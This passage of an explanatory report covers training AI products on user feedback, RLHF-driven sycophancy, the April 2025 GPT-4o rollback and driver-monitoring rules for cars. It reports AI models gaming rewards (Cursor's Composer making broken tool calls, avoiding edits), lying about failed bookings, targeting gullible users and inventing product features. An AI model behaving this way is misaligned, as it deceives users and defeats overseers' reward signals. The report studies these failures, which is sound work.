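| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.66 | 31.80 |

Using the complaints improved results in three of four cases on MT-Bench, which has short questions, but worsened them in all four on WildBench, where questions are longer and more complex. Liu and colleagues suggest that models trained to guess users' unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

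Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the evaluation instead. They planted errors in good answers, for example by changing a command that deletes inactive accounts into one that deletes every account. A model then revised each answer with or without feedback about the error. Feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86.3 to 95.6 per cent for a large model and from 42.7 to 77.9 per cent for a small one.

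The researchers then took the cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem and asked another model which revision was better. On complaints from real conversations, this judge chose the corrected answer only 34 per cent of the time for the large model and 54 per cent for the small one. Since Liu and colleagues also used models as judges, their tests may have missed some real improvements.

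The evidence from real conversations is weaker than the evidence from planted errors. In the real conversations, an answer counted as fixed if it addressed the user's complaint, which favours the model that had read the complaint. Agreement between this automatic measure and human judgement was low (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Better revisions of individual answers also don't prove that training on the feedback improves a model's answers to new questions.

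*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a newer method that learns from the user's next message. It compares how the model would have answered the earlier request before and after seeing that message, and trains the model towards the second answer. If the user has moved on, say from an email to a multiplication problem, the message has almost no effect on training, so the method avoids treating every follow-up as a complaint.

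### Learning from accepted suggestions

The code editor Cursor gets feedback without asking for it, because developers accept or ignore its suggestions as they work. Its Tab model predicts the developer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains how Cursor trains the model on these reactions.

In a simplified version of the reward, the model gets 0.75 for a suggestion that the developer accepts, −0.25 for one they reject, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the probability of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

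0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best when it shows a suggestion only if p is above 25 per cent. This is Horvitz's threshold, H / (H + B), with a harm of 0.25 and a benefit of 0.75. The actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on possible further edits elsewhere in the code.

Cursor can't keep training on old user reactions. A recorded reaction applies to the answer the user saw, and a different answer might have produced a different reaction (*Verifiable Self-Evolution for Open-Ended Dialogue Skills via Future-Feedback Prediction*, 2026). Cursor's training method also requires suggestions from the current version of the model. The company therefore releases a new version, collects reactions and trains again every 1.5 to 2 hours.

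The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and developers accepted a 28 per cent higher share of them. If the old model showed 1,000 suggestions and developers accepted 300, the new one would show 790 and they would accept about 303. Developers would get roughly the same help, but unwanted suggestions would fall from 700 to about 487.

In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described a similar process for Cursor's coding agent, Composer, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. They report that Cursor can release an improved version as often as every five hours, after testing it for signs of decline. In a comparison between users of different versions, the improved version's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, and its users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

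Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent called a tool incorrectly, so the agent learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. A team that counted questions as a sign of caution might have welcomed this, but Cursor noticed that the agent was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

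A product team learns more from whether an edit stays in the code than from whether the developer accepts it, since people often accept a suggestion and then rewrite it. But an edit can stay because nobody has checked it. Given how many dangerous commands testers approved in Anthropic's experiment, a team shouldn't assume that developers have examined everything they keep.

### Feedback that changes one user's product

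Some feedback should never be used to change the shared model. Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan, a correction that would be wrong for most other users. A model classified only 47.9 per cent of real feedback cases as ones that should apply to everyone who asked the same question.

Such preferences are better kept in a memory outside the model, one of the two routes for feedback described in *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026). A product can add the stored text to later requests and remove it when the user changes their mind. The text may come from the product's own notes about the user, the user's custom instructions for all conversations, or saved rules for a particular project or type of task.

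To predict what a correction will do, the user needs to see what the product has concluded from it. From the change of "Dear Dr Okafor" to "Hi Chidi", the email assistant could conclude that its owner uses first names with Chidi, with everyone at Chidi's company, or with all clients. A useful interface would:

- show the proposed rule in plain words and let the owner edit it;
- ask whether it applies to this email, this client or everyone;
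- preview the rule on a few past drafts, as Herrmann's plant operator tests a new alarm threshold on old cases;
- mark later drafts that use the rule, with a link to change or delete it;
- explain which rule applies when two conflict.

Asking all this after every edit would cause the same fatigue as approval prompts. The assistant could wait until the owner has made the same change several times, then propose a rule once.

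Personal rules can also hide problems from the product team. If thousands of users tell an assistant to write less formally, they will stop complaining, but new users will still get the formal version. The team could learn that the default needs changing by counting how many users save similar rules.

### Does a rating send the conversation for training?

Giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can share far more than the rating. The table summarises the current terms in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and the two companies' related help pages.

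| Product | Conversations without a rating | Conversations with a rating |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Codex for individuals | OpenAI may train on them unless the user opts out | OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out |
| OpenAI's API | No training by default | If the organisation allows it, users of the Playground, a testing page, can share the conversation so far, including files |
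| Claude for individuals | Anthropic may train on them if the user has allowed it | Anthropic stores the entire conversation |
| Claude for businesses | No training by default | Anthropic may train on the entire conversation and stores it for up to five years |

For business customers, Anthropic separates feedback from user and customer identifiers before using it, and administrators can turn off the rating buttons. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer private chats that they don't use for training, called Temporary Chat in ChatGPT and Incognito in Claude.

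Users can't work out these rules from the buttons. In the OpenAI forum thread *Thumbs up/down appear = Conversation used for training?*, o.auth worried that the thumbs meant OpenAI was using their data. Another user replied that the buttons stay visible after someone opts out. OpenAI's help article now explains what a rating does, but someone who has opted out has little reason to read it again before rating a response.

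A conversation with an email assistant may contain messages from clients, who have no say in whether the user rates a draft. A clearer design would show what a rating will share before the user submits it, and let the user share only the relevant passage. This could also improve the feedback, because lawyers and doctors have good reason not to rate confidential work if rating it shares the whole conversation. The team may then learn least about some of the most consequential uses.

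### Asking better questions

A team gets more useful answers if it asks about one aspect of the output at a time. Cloudscape's *Generative AI feedback*, part of a design system for web products, recommends following a thumbs-down with a short question, a list of reasons to tick and an optional text box. For an email draft, the reasons might include "wrong fact", "wrong tone" and "ignored my instruction". Separating facts from tone would help the team tell general errors from personal preferences.

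Feedback depends on when users give it, because they can only judge what they know at the time. Someone who rates a travel plan immediately may be rating how well it reads, while someone who rates it after the trip knows whether the connections worked. Jackson and colleagues expect a similar change as Composer takes on longer tasks, with users giving feedback less often but judging a complete result instead of a single edit. Asking a random sample of users would reduce the bias towards people with strong opinions, though many would still ignore the question.

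Sharma and colleagues built several feedback aids into FeedbackGPT, a chat interface. Users can highlight a passage and comment on it, so they don't have to describe where the problem is. If they know something is wrong but can't explain it, they can open a panel and answer short questions from the model until the complaint is specific. One interviewee had complained that a chatbot "apologized but repeats the same answer". In FeedbackGPT, users can undo a change or compare two versions side by side to check whether the model's changes match their comments.

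Twenty people each completed one writing task with ChatGPT and another with FeedbackGPT, and gave more frequent and higher-quality feedback with FeedbackGPT. Quality was judged by whether a comment referred to the user's goal, specified what to change and was clear. An increase in frequency is harder to interpret than an increase in quality, because users also comment more when a product keeps getting things wrong. The side-by-side view helps here because users who can see what changed can tell the team whether a correction worked.

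## What goes wrong when a model is trained on user ratings?

Clear feedback shows what users liked, which may differ from what was accurate or good for them. A model trained on ratings becomes more likely to produce whatever earned good ratings before. Users reward correct answers, but they also reward answers that agree with them, sound confident or flatter them, so training on their ratings can increase sycophancy.

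### How a slight preference grows

In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. The developer then trains the main model to produce answers that score highly. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes rate one answer at a time. A developer can turn these votes into a score too, or use the rated answers directly as good and bad examples.

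Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens when raters favour agreement. In the usual model of such choices, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores, r:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The idealised version of training multiplies the model's original probability of giving each answer by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here r is the answer's score, and β measures how strongly training pushes the model towards high scores.

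As an illustration, suppose a user states a false belief, and the model can either agree or correct them. Before training on ratings, it agrees 20 per cent of the time. If raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60 per cent of comparisons, that answer scores higher than the correction by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power β, where β is the weight training gives to the score.

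| Strength of training (β) | How often the model agrees with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

If raters modestly prefer agreement, training on their ratings can produce a model that nearly always agrees with users. The effect is small if the model almost never agreed beforehand, because training has little to amplify. It can occur even when raters score corrections higher on average. Strong training favours the highest-scoring answers, so a few agreeing answers with top scores can outweigh many corrections with fairly good ones.

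Raters seem to prefer answers that agree with the user. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of human preference data in which people were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's views. Shapira and colleagues found in their own computational experiments that higher scores for agreement were common and predicted whether training would make a model more sycophantic.

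### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of the company's two accounts, attributes this behaviour to an excessive focus on short-term feedback.

The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

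OpenAI's tests before release gave conflicting results:

- Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. None of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares the results, users seemed to like the update.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy.

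OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. Its A/B tests measure votes, preferences between answers and patterns of use. Training on the new signal had pushed the model to do well on measures close to the first two, so a good result could mean that the model had become more helpful or only more flattering. The expert testers' impressions were vaguer but more independent.

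By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good, and to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some updates early.

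OpenAI published both accounts within about a week of the release and called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish the weights of the reward signals or compare versions trained with and without the votes. The episode therefore shows that votes can fail to reveal sycophancy, but not how much of the sycophancy the votes caused.

### Manipulating the users who reward it

Five months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had tested what happens when a model learns mainly from ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, collected new ratings and repeated the process. They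 used about 128,000 opening situations in four settings.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the user to act on it |
| Travel booking, where the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the failure | Say that the booking worked, or discourage the user from booking |
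| Advice on trying something harmful | The user's enjoyment after trying it | Leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

At first, every simulated user could be won over in these ways. A more realistic version of the therapy setting limited this weakness to a minority, whose background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when this minority was only 2 per cent of users, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else suitable advice. It did so even when the descriptions didn't say that these users were gullible.

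This kind of harm is hard to find by sampling. If 2 per cent of conversations are affected, a random sample of 100 has a 13 per cent chance of containing none. Standard tests can miss it too, because their questions were written for other purposes and may never include the cues that trigger the behaviour. In the 2 per cent condition, the trained model scored no worse than the original on tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

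The researchers tried two remedies. One was to mix in safety-training examples, but this did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up 75 per cent of the data. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have been falsely reassured.

The other remedy was to filter the training data with a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, which read each conversation and removed the harmful ones. This often helped, but its success was limited. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the obvious harm, but the model being trained learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained. In the other two settings, the filter often missed subtle manipulation. With the filter in place, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and instead talked users out of travelling,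 for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination.

Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they designed to reward bad behaviour, and they concede that the setting with harmful advice was unrealistic. So the experiment can't show how often this happens in products, but it shows that a developer can unintentionally train a model to manipulate people. The researchers got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training led models to mislead human raters about facts and code.

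### What sycophantic advice does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a kind of sycophancy that involves no factual error in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. For example, if someone writes "I think I did something wrong", a chatbot might reply that they did what was right for them, which contradicts their words but may still be what they want to hear.

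The researchers first tested 11 models, since superseded, on requests for advice and descriptions of harmful acts. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time.

Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then measured the effects. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows the estimated effect of a sycophantic reply compared with a critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

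| Measure | First scenario experiment (804 people) | Second scenario experiment (801) | Live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, the 95 per cent interval for the effect on willingness to make amends ran from −0.75 to −0.22, so the effect was probably real but may have been small. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and half of those who had read a sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the others.

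A product team that relied on these quality ratings would choose the sycophantic version. Users couldn't easily warn the team either, because many described the sycophantic replies as objective or fair. In the second scenario experiment, telling people that the advice came from an AI lowered their trust in it but didn't measurably reduce its effect on their judgement.

According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, the researchers instructed one live chatbot in the comparison to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. They had no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. Some participants may have disliked criticism more than they liked flattery, so a balanced adviser might have scored as well as the sycophantic one. The study also measured what people said they would do after one conversation,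 so it can't show whether friendships suffered.

### When people approve of conversations that may harm them

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a similar pattern in real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They used a model to identify the risk that a user would form false beliefs, hand over moral judgements to Claude, or let it make personal decisions such as what to write to a partner. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of the model's labels were within one severity level of a human's.

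Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any of the three risks appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

To find out whether users liked such conversations, the researchers examined more than 500,000 that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe level of any of the three risks had a higher share of thumbs-up votes than the average. The result changed when the conversation contained signs that harm had occurred:

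- Users who had sent a message written by Claude and regretted it, or had adopted a moral judgement that wasn't their own, gave fewer thumbs-up votes than average.
- Users who had come to believe something false still gave more than average, presumably because they hadn't realised that it was false.

These are correlations in data from people who chose to vote. Nobody knows how these users would have rated a more cautious answer, and they may have valued other things about the conversation, such as sympathy. But the votes failed to flag many of the conversations that most needed attention.

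### Asking users later

One remedy is to ask users for a rating once they know how things turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated customers who asked a shopping assistant to help them choose between three products. The assistant could see each product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. A purchase that failed to meet the customer's requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, with higher scores for prices closer to that of the cheapest suitable option.

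Training the assistant on ratings given immediately after the conversation raised customers' satisfaction but pushed their average score below zero, meaning that on average they would have been better off buying nothing. In one case, the assistant claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, although neither did. Training on ratings given after customers learned what they had bought raised both satisfaction and scores, and the assistant admitted that no television met the requirement. An online study with human participants also favoured the assistant trained on later ratings.

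The researchers used a language model to simulate the outcomes instead of waiting for real purchases. The simulation didn't use the assistant's claims, so the assistant gained nothing by exaggerating.

Rating advice after its outcome is known suits shopping because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. Advice about a quarrel is harder to rate because its outcome may take months to appear and have many causes. Ratings of Claude conversations suggest another limit. Later ratings could capture a user's regret over a message, but someone who still believes a conspiracy theory a month later will probably still approve of the conversation that encouraged it.

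### Other checks on ratings

Expert judgement helps only if it can overrule user ratings. OpenAI's testers noticed that something was off, but the company gave more weight to users' approval. It has promised to block releases based on such warnings, which addresses that mistake, but experts can test only a few conversations.

Developers can also build other standards into the reward. Sharma and colleagues took a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers and tested it on 360 artificial requests designed to invite the three risks. Selecting the answers it scored highest didn't substantially change the share of risky ones. This is better than raw votes would suggest, but the broader reward didn't solve the problem by itself.

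A separate test for sycophancy before release is easy to run and would have filled an obvious gap in OpenAI's process. A developer could run the old and new versions of a model on the 2,000 Reddit posts. If the old version sided with the writer half the time, a rise of more than about three percentage points would probably not be due to chance. This test can catch a general shift like the one in GPT-4o, but it could miss a model that manipulates only a few users. Williams and colleagues recommend also inspecting suspicious answers to the kinds of requests the model saw in training, which usually only the developer can do.

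Giving ratings less weight reduces the pressure on a model to agree with users, but there is no general rule for how low the weight should be. Votes were only one of several signals used to train GPT-4o, and in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the model learned harmful behaviour even when ratings supplied a quarter of the data.

Shapira and colleagues propose a more precise correction, a penalty just large enough to stop training from making the model agree with false beliefs more often. In the earlier illustration, subtracting 0.41 from the agreeing answer's score would keep the rate at 20 per cent, however strong the training, but it wouldn't remove the sycophancy that existed before training. The developer must also be able to tell when a user is wrong, which is easier for arithmetic than for a dispute between friends.

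### Why developers still need ratings

Developers can't drop user ratings altogether, because they don't know what each user wants. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and that real use reveals problems its tests miss. User feedback helped alert the company to the faulty update. OpenAI also argued that no single default personality could suit all of the about 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time.

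Replacing users' judgement with the developer's is also risky. Sharma and colleagues argue that people must discover their own values, and that an AI can disempower them by substituting its own, even with good intentions. A company that overrode every rating it considered unwise could do this to millions of people.

Letting each user shape their own assistant avoids imposing one standard on everyone, and OpenAI promised more such options after the rollback. But an assistant that adapts to one person can learn what flatters that person. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

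It is better to rely on ratings only for what users can judge. A person using an email assistant can best judge whether a draft sounds like them, but can't tell from the assistant's summary whether it sent the email to the right client. The simulated travellers rewarded false reports of success because they couldn't see the booking tool fail. If the interface had shown them the error, they could have given those reports lower ratings.

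## How do cars check that the driver is supervising?

A driver has only seconds to prevent a collision and can't undo one. At 120 km/h, a driver who looks away for five seconds travels about 167 metres. Car makers have therefore added systems that monitor whether the driver is supervising the car. Few software agents check their users this way, but OpenAI's watch mode, which paused an agent when the user left a sensitive page, was a simple version of the same idea.

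### The levels of driving automation

The engineering association SAE International defines six levels of driving automation in its standard J3016, separate from Sheridan and Verplank's ten.

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Warns or brakes in an emergency at most | Drives |
| 1: driver assistance | Steers or controls its speed | Does the rest of the driving |
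| 2: partial automation | Steers and controls its speed | Watches the road at all times |
| 3: conditional automation | Drives itself under set conditions | May look away, but must take over on request |
| 4: high automation | Drives itself under set conditions and reaches a safe stop without help | Nothing, while those conditions hold |
| 5: full automation | Drives itself wherever a person could | Nothing |

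Level 2 and Level 3 cars differ in who must notice a problem. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the international rule for Level 2 systems, explains that only a system at Level 3 or above may let the driver disengage. Such a system has to manage every situation one could reasonably expect under its operating conditions. A Level 2 system may fail to recognise a hazard and give no warning, so the driver must already be watching.

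The level therefore doesn't measure how capable the car is. A Level 2 car may cross a busy city without help, while a Level 3 car may work only in motorway traffic. Yet only the driver of the Level 3 car can read a message on the way. The introduction to Regulation 171 warns that drivers may become more complacent as Level 2 systems improve.

### Mode confusion

Mode confusion is when someone believes a machine is in one mode but it is in another. Researchers first studied it in airline cockpits, where an autopilot can respond to the same control in different ways. In January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus crashed into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. The most widely accepted explanation is that the crew meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode that treated the entry as 3,300 feet per minute, which was roughly four times as steep.

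A driver can make a similar mistake without pressing anything. Under Regulation 171, a system that is "on" may be either active or on stand-by, when it doesn't control steering or speed. If the system goes to stand-by because the lane markings have disappeared, a driver who misses the signal may think it is still steering. In a car with both Level 2 and Level 3 systems, a driver could also look away while Level 2 is running, thinking it is Level 3.

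The regulation has several rules against this. The system must be off each time the driver starts the car, and only a deliberate action can turn it on. When the driver turns it off, no other system may automatically take over continuous steering or speed control. The display must also clearly distinguish the system from any Level 3 system in the same car. These rules make the mode easier to see, but the driver still has to look at the display.

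### How driver monitoring works

Driver monitoring has five parts: a sensor, a rule for deciding whether the driver is inattentive, a sequence of warnings, a penalty, and a fallback if the driver never responds.

| Sensor | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Steering torque | Small twisting forces on the wheel | Where the driver is looking, and hands that rest on the wheel without turning it |
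| Touch | Contact with the rim of the wheel | Where the driver is looking, and whether the hand is ready to steer |
| Camera | The direction of the eyes and head, and often whether the eyes are closed | A driver who faces the road but is thinking about something else |

Drivers can also fool the sensors. A weight on the wheel can imitate the pull of a hand. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla owners have defeated the cabin camera with sunglasses, doll heads and photographs of themselves. Combining sensors makes cheating harder, but the introduction to Regulation 171 acknowledges that current monitoring can't directly detect "cognitive disengagement".

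The rule for interpreting the sensor's signal specifies which directions count as watching the road, how long the driver may look elsewhere, and how long they must look back before the timer resets. A lenient rule lets drivers read a text message without a warning, but a strict one produces false alarms when they check a mirror or a junction, which may teach them to ignore the warnings.

Warnings usually begin with a symbol or light and progress to sounds or vibration. Their content also matters, because a prompt can offer a tired driver more automation when they may be unfit to supervise it. According to Popa, the US congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi objected to a Tesla prompt that encouraged drowsy drivers to "stay focused with FSD" (the company's driver-assistance system).

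The usual penalty is a lockout, which makes the system temporarily unavailable. This gives drivers a reason to respond to the warnings if they can. A driver who has fainted needs the fallback, in which the car slows down and stops. Stopping is dangerous if the car is in a fast lane with traffic behind it.

### What UN Regulation 171 requires

Regulation 171 came into force in September 2024. Its original text requires the car to monitor both the driver's hands and eyes, and sets the latest time each warning may come. The table shows the limits for a driver who looks away at 120 km/h and never looks back.

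| Time since looking away | What the car must have done by then | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Asked the driver to look at the road | 167 m |
| 8 seconds | Repeated the request more forcefully, with sound or vibration | 267 m |
| 13 seconds | Told the driver to take control immediately | 433 m |
| 18 seconds | Started to bring the car to a safe stop | 600 m |

These are upper limits, and a manufacturer can warn earlier or skip a stage. But they are timed from when the driver stops paying attention, not from when a hazard appears. If traffic stops 150 metres ahead just as the driver looks down, the car may reach the stopped cars before the first warning is due. Regulation 171 also requires automatic emergency braking, which may prevent that crash or make it less severe.

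The time limits for taking hands off the wheel are longer. The car must ask the driver to hold the wheel once their hands have been off it for five seconds, or ten if it can confirm that their eyes are on the road. If they don't respond, it must add sound or vibration within another ten seconds, and begin to stop within ten more. A driver who watches the road but ignores every request could travel for 30 seconds, or a kilometre at 120 km/h, before the car begins to stop.

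Looking at the dashboard doesn't count as watching the road, but looking back at the road for as little as 0.2 seconds can count as re-engaging. If that were the only rule, a driver could look at a phone for 4.9 seconds, glance at the road for 0.2 seconds and repeat, spending 96 per cent of the time looking away without getting a warning. The regulation requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short glances away, for example by making the driver look at the road for longer, but it doesn't set a figure, so much depends on the manufacturer's design.

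The minimum penalty is also mild. If inattention has triggered the stopping procedure more than once, manufacturers must lock the driver out for the rest of the journey, but restarting the car can end the lockout. They can choose a stricter penalty.

Taking over has to be easy as well. Drivers can override the steering with a force of no more than 50 newtons, about the weight of a five-kilogram bag. If they brake harder than the system, it is not allowed to resume control of the speed until they take a separate action. This helps prevent the car from accelerating again just after the driver slows down for something the system didn't detect.

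Regulation 171 also requires companies' manuals, videos and websites to explain the system's limits and the driver's responsibilities. They must not mislead customers about what the system can do or its level of automation. The introduction adds that companies should not use marketing terms that national authorities have judged misleading. This matters for "Full Self-Driving", which is a Level 2 product.

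### Hands-free driving

Later amendments relax the requirement to hold the wheel. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) summarises the first series, which has since been adopted. That series allows systems to skip asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel, and to start some manoeuvres themselves. In January 2026, UNECE delegates endorsed further changes. According to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026), by the campaign group European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), these would let a car overtake without the driver's explicit confirmation. Drivers could keep their hands off the wheel during this on motorways, but would have to hold it on other roads.

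On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this moves a lane change from level 5 (approval) to level 6 (a short time to object). The original text of Regulation 171 already set a notice period of at least three seconds, where possible, for such manoeuvres. In that time, a car at 120 km/h covers 100 metres, and the driver has to read the message, check the next lane and decide whether to intervene.

Hands-free driving also makes the camera more important, because the wheel no longer provides a routine second check. At UNECE, Norway's representative welcomed stronger driver-monitoring rules but had reservations about the amendments. According to GlobalAutoRegs, he thought the new hands-free situations and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring Level 2 systems too close to automated driving. The working party still sent the proposal to a vote in June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) summarises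 another proposal, which would allow hands-free driving at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads.

### Regulation 157 and the handover at Level 3

UN Regulation 157, registered in January 2021, covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It originally limited them to 60 km/h, but later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h and permitted lane changes.

When a Level 3 system reaches the end of its operating conditions, it prompts the driver to take over and keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver doesn't respond, the system must wait at least ten seconds after the prompt before starting its emergency stop, except in cases such as a severe failure. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 361 metres in ten seconds. The driver can use that time to put down a phone, look around and work out what is happening.

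A Level 2 system checks whether the driver is watching the road, while a Level 3 system checks whether they could take over. Regulation 157 requires the driver to be in the seat with the belt fastened, and the car to look for signs of availability such as blinking, deliberate movement or use of the controls. A driver can meet these requirements while reading, but not while asleep. If the driver is watching a film on the car's own screen, it must stop when the request to take over appears.

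The regulation guarantees time to respond, but it can't guarantee that ten seconds is enough for every driver.

### What US federal rules require

In the European Union, an authority must approve a system before anyone can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them afterwards, as RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, explains in its account of the Tesla approval.

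No US federal safety standard specifically requires driver monitoring in Level 2 cars or sets the timing of its warnings. Companies must report certain serious crashes involving Level 2 systems, and the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can investigate defects and seek a recall. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the driver checks in its Autopilot system.

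Regulators need good information to oversee these systems after sale. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that Tesla withheld the software versions and the descriptions of both crashes from the public reports. NHTSA can act on unpublished information, but outside researchers can't use it to compare companies' monitoring.

### Safety ratings

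With no federal standard in place, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, has tried to influence car makers with ratings. Under IIHS's *Automation safeguards test and rating protocol*, a system should make sure drivers keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel or ready to grab it. To get a "good" rating, it must monitor both gaze and hand position, use several kinds of escalating alert, involve the driver in automatic lane changes, and not work when the seat belt is unfastened, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024).

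CollisionWeek's *IIHS Says First Partial Driving Automation Ratings Show Vehicle Manufacturers Have Work* (2024) reports that none of the first 14 systems IIHS rated earned a "good" rating in March 2024. One was rated "acceptable" (Lexus Teammate), two "marginal" and 11 "poor". IIHS researcher Alexandra Mueller, quoted in Autobody News' *IIHS Ratings Expose Driving Automation Flaws*, said that many systems didn't adequately check whether drivers were looking at the road, and that many gave reminders that were too late or too weak.

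However, in each category at least one system did well, according to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*. Manufacturers could therefore fix the faults with existing technology, sometimes through a software update. Such fixes can quickly make a rating out of date. The ratings measure whether a car has safeguards that IIHS considers sensible, not how many crashes those safeguards prevent.

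Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, introduced an assisted-driving grade in 2020 that limits the credit a car can earn for its driving ability if the car does little to keep the driver engaged. In the first round, the Tesla Model 3 scored 87 out of 100 for assistance but only 36 for driver engagement, so the lower score counted. The limit reflects the worry that drivers will rely too much on a capable car that monitors them poorly.

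Since 2026, Euro NCAP's main star ratings have given more credit for driver monitoring. They reward systems that track the eyes and head continuously, detect distraction and signs of impairment, and adapt the car's other safety systems in response. For example, a car could give an earlier collision warning to a driver who is looking away. This uses the monitor to help drivers respond to a hazard as well as to enforce a rule.

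### Super Cruise, BlueCruise and Tesla's system

General Motors, Ford and Tesla sell Level 2 systems that allow hands-free driving, but they limit it in different ways. The table describes each system's general design, which varies by model, country and software version.

| | GM Super Cruise | Ford BlueCruise | Tesla FSD (Supervised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it works | Roads that GM has mapped | Approved sections of motorway-type roads | Motorways and ordinary streets |
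| Main check on the driver | Camera on head and eyes | Camera on head and eyes | Camera on head and eyes, plus steering input |
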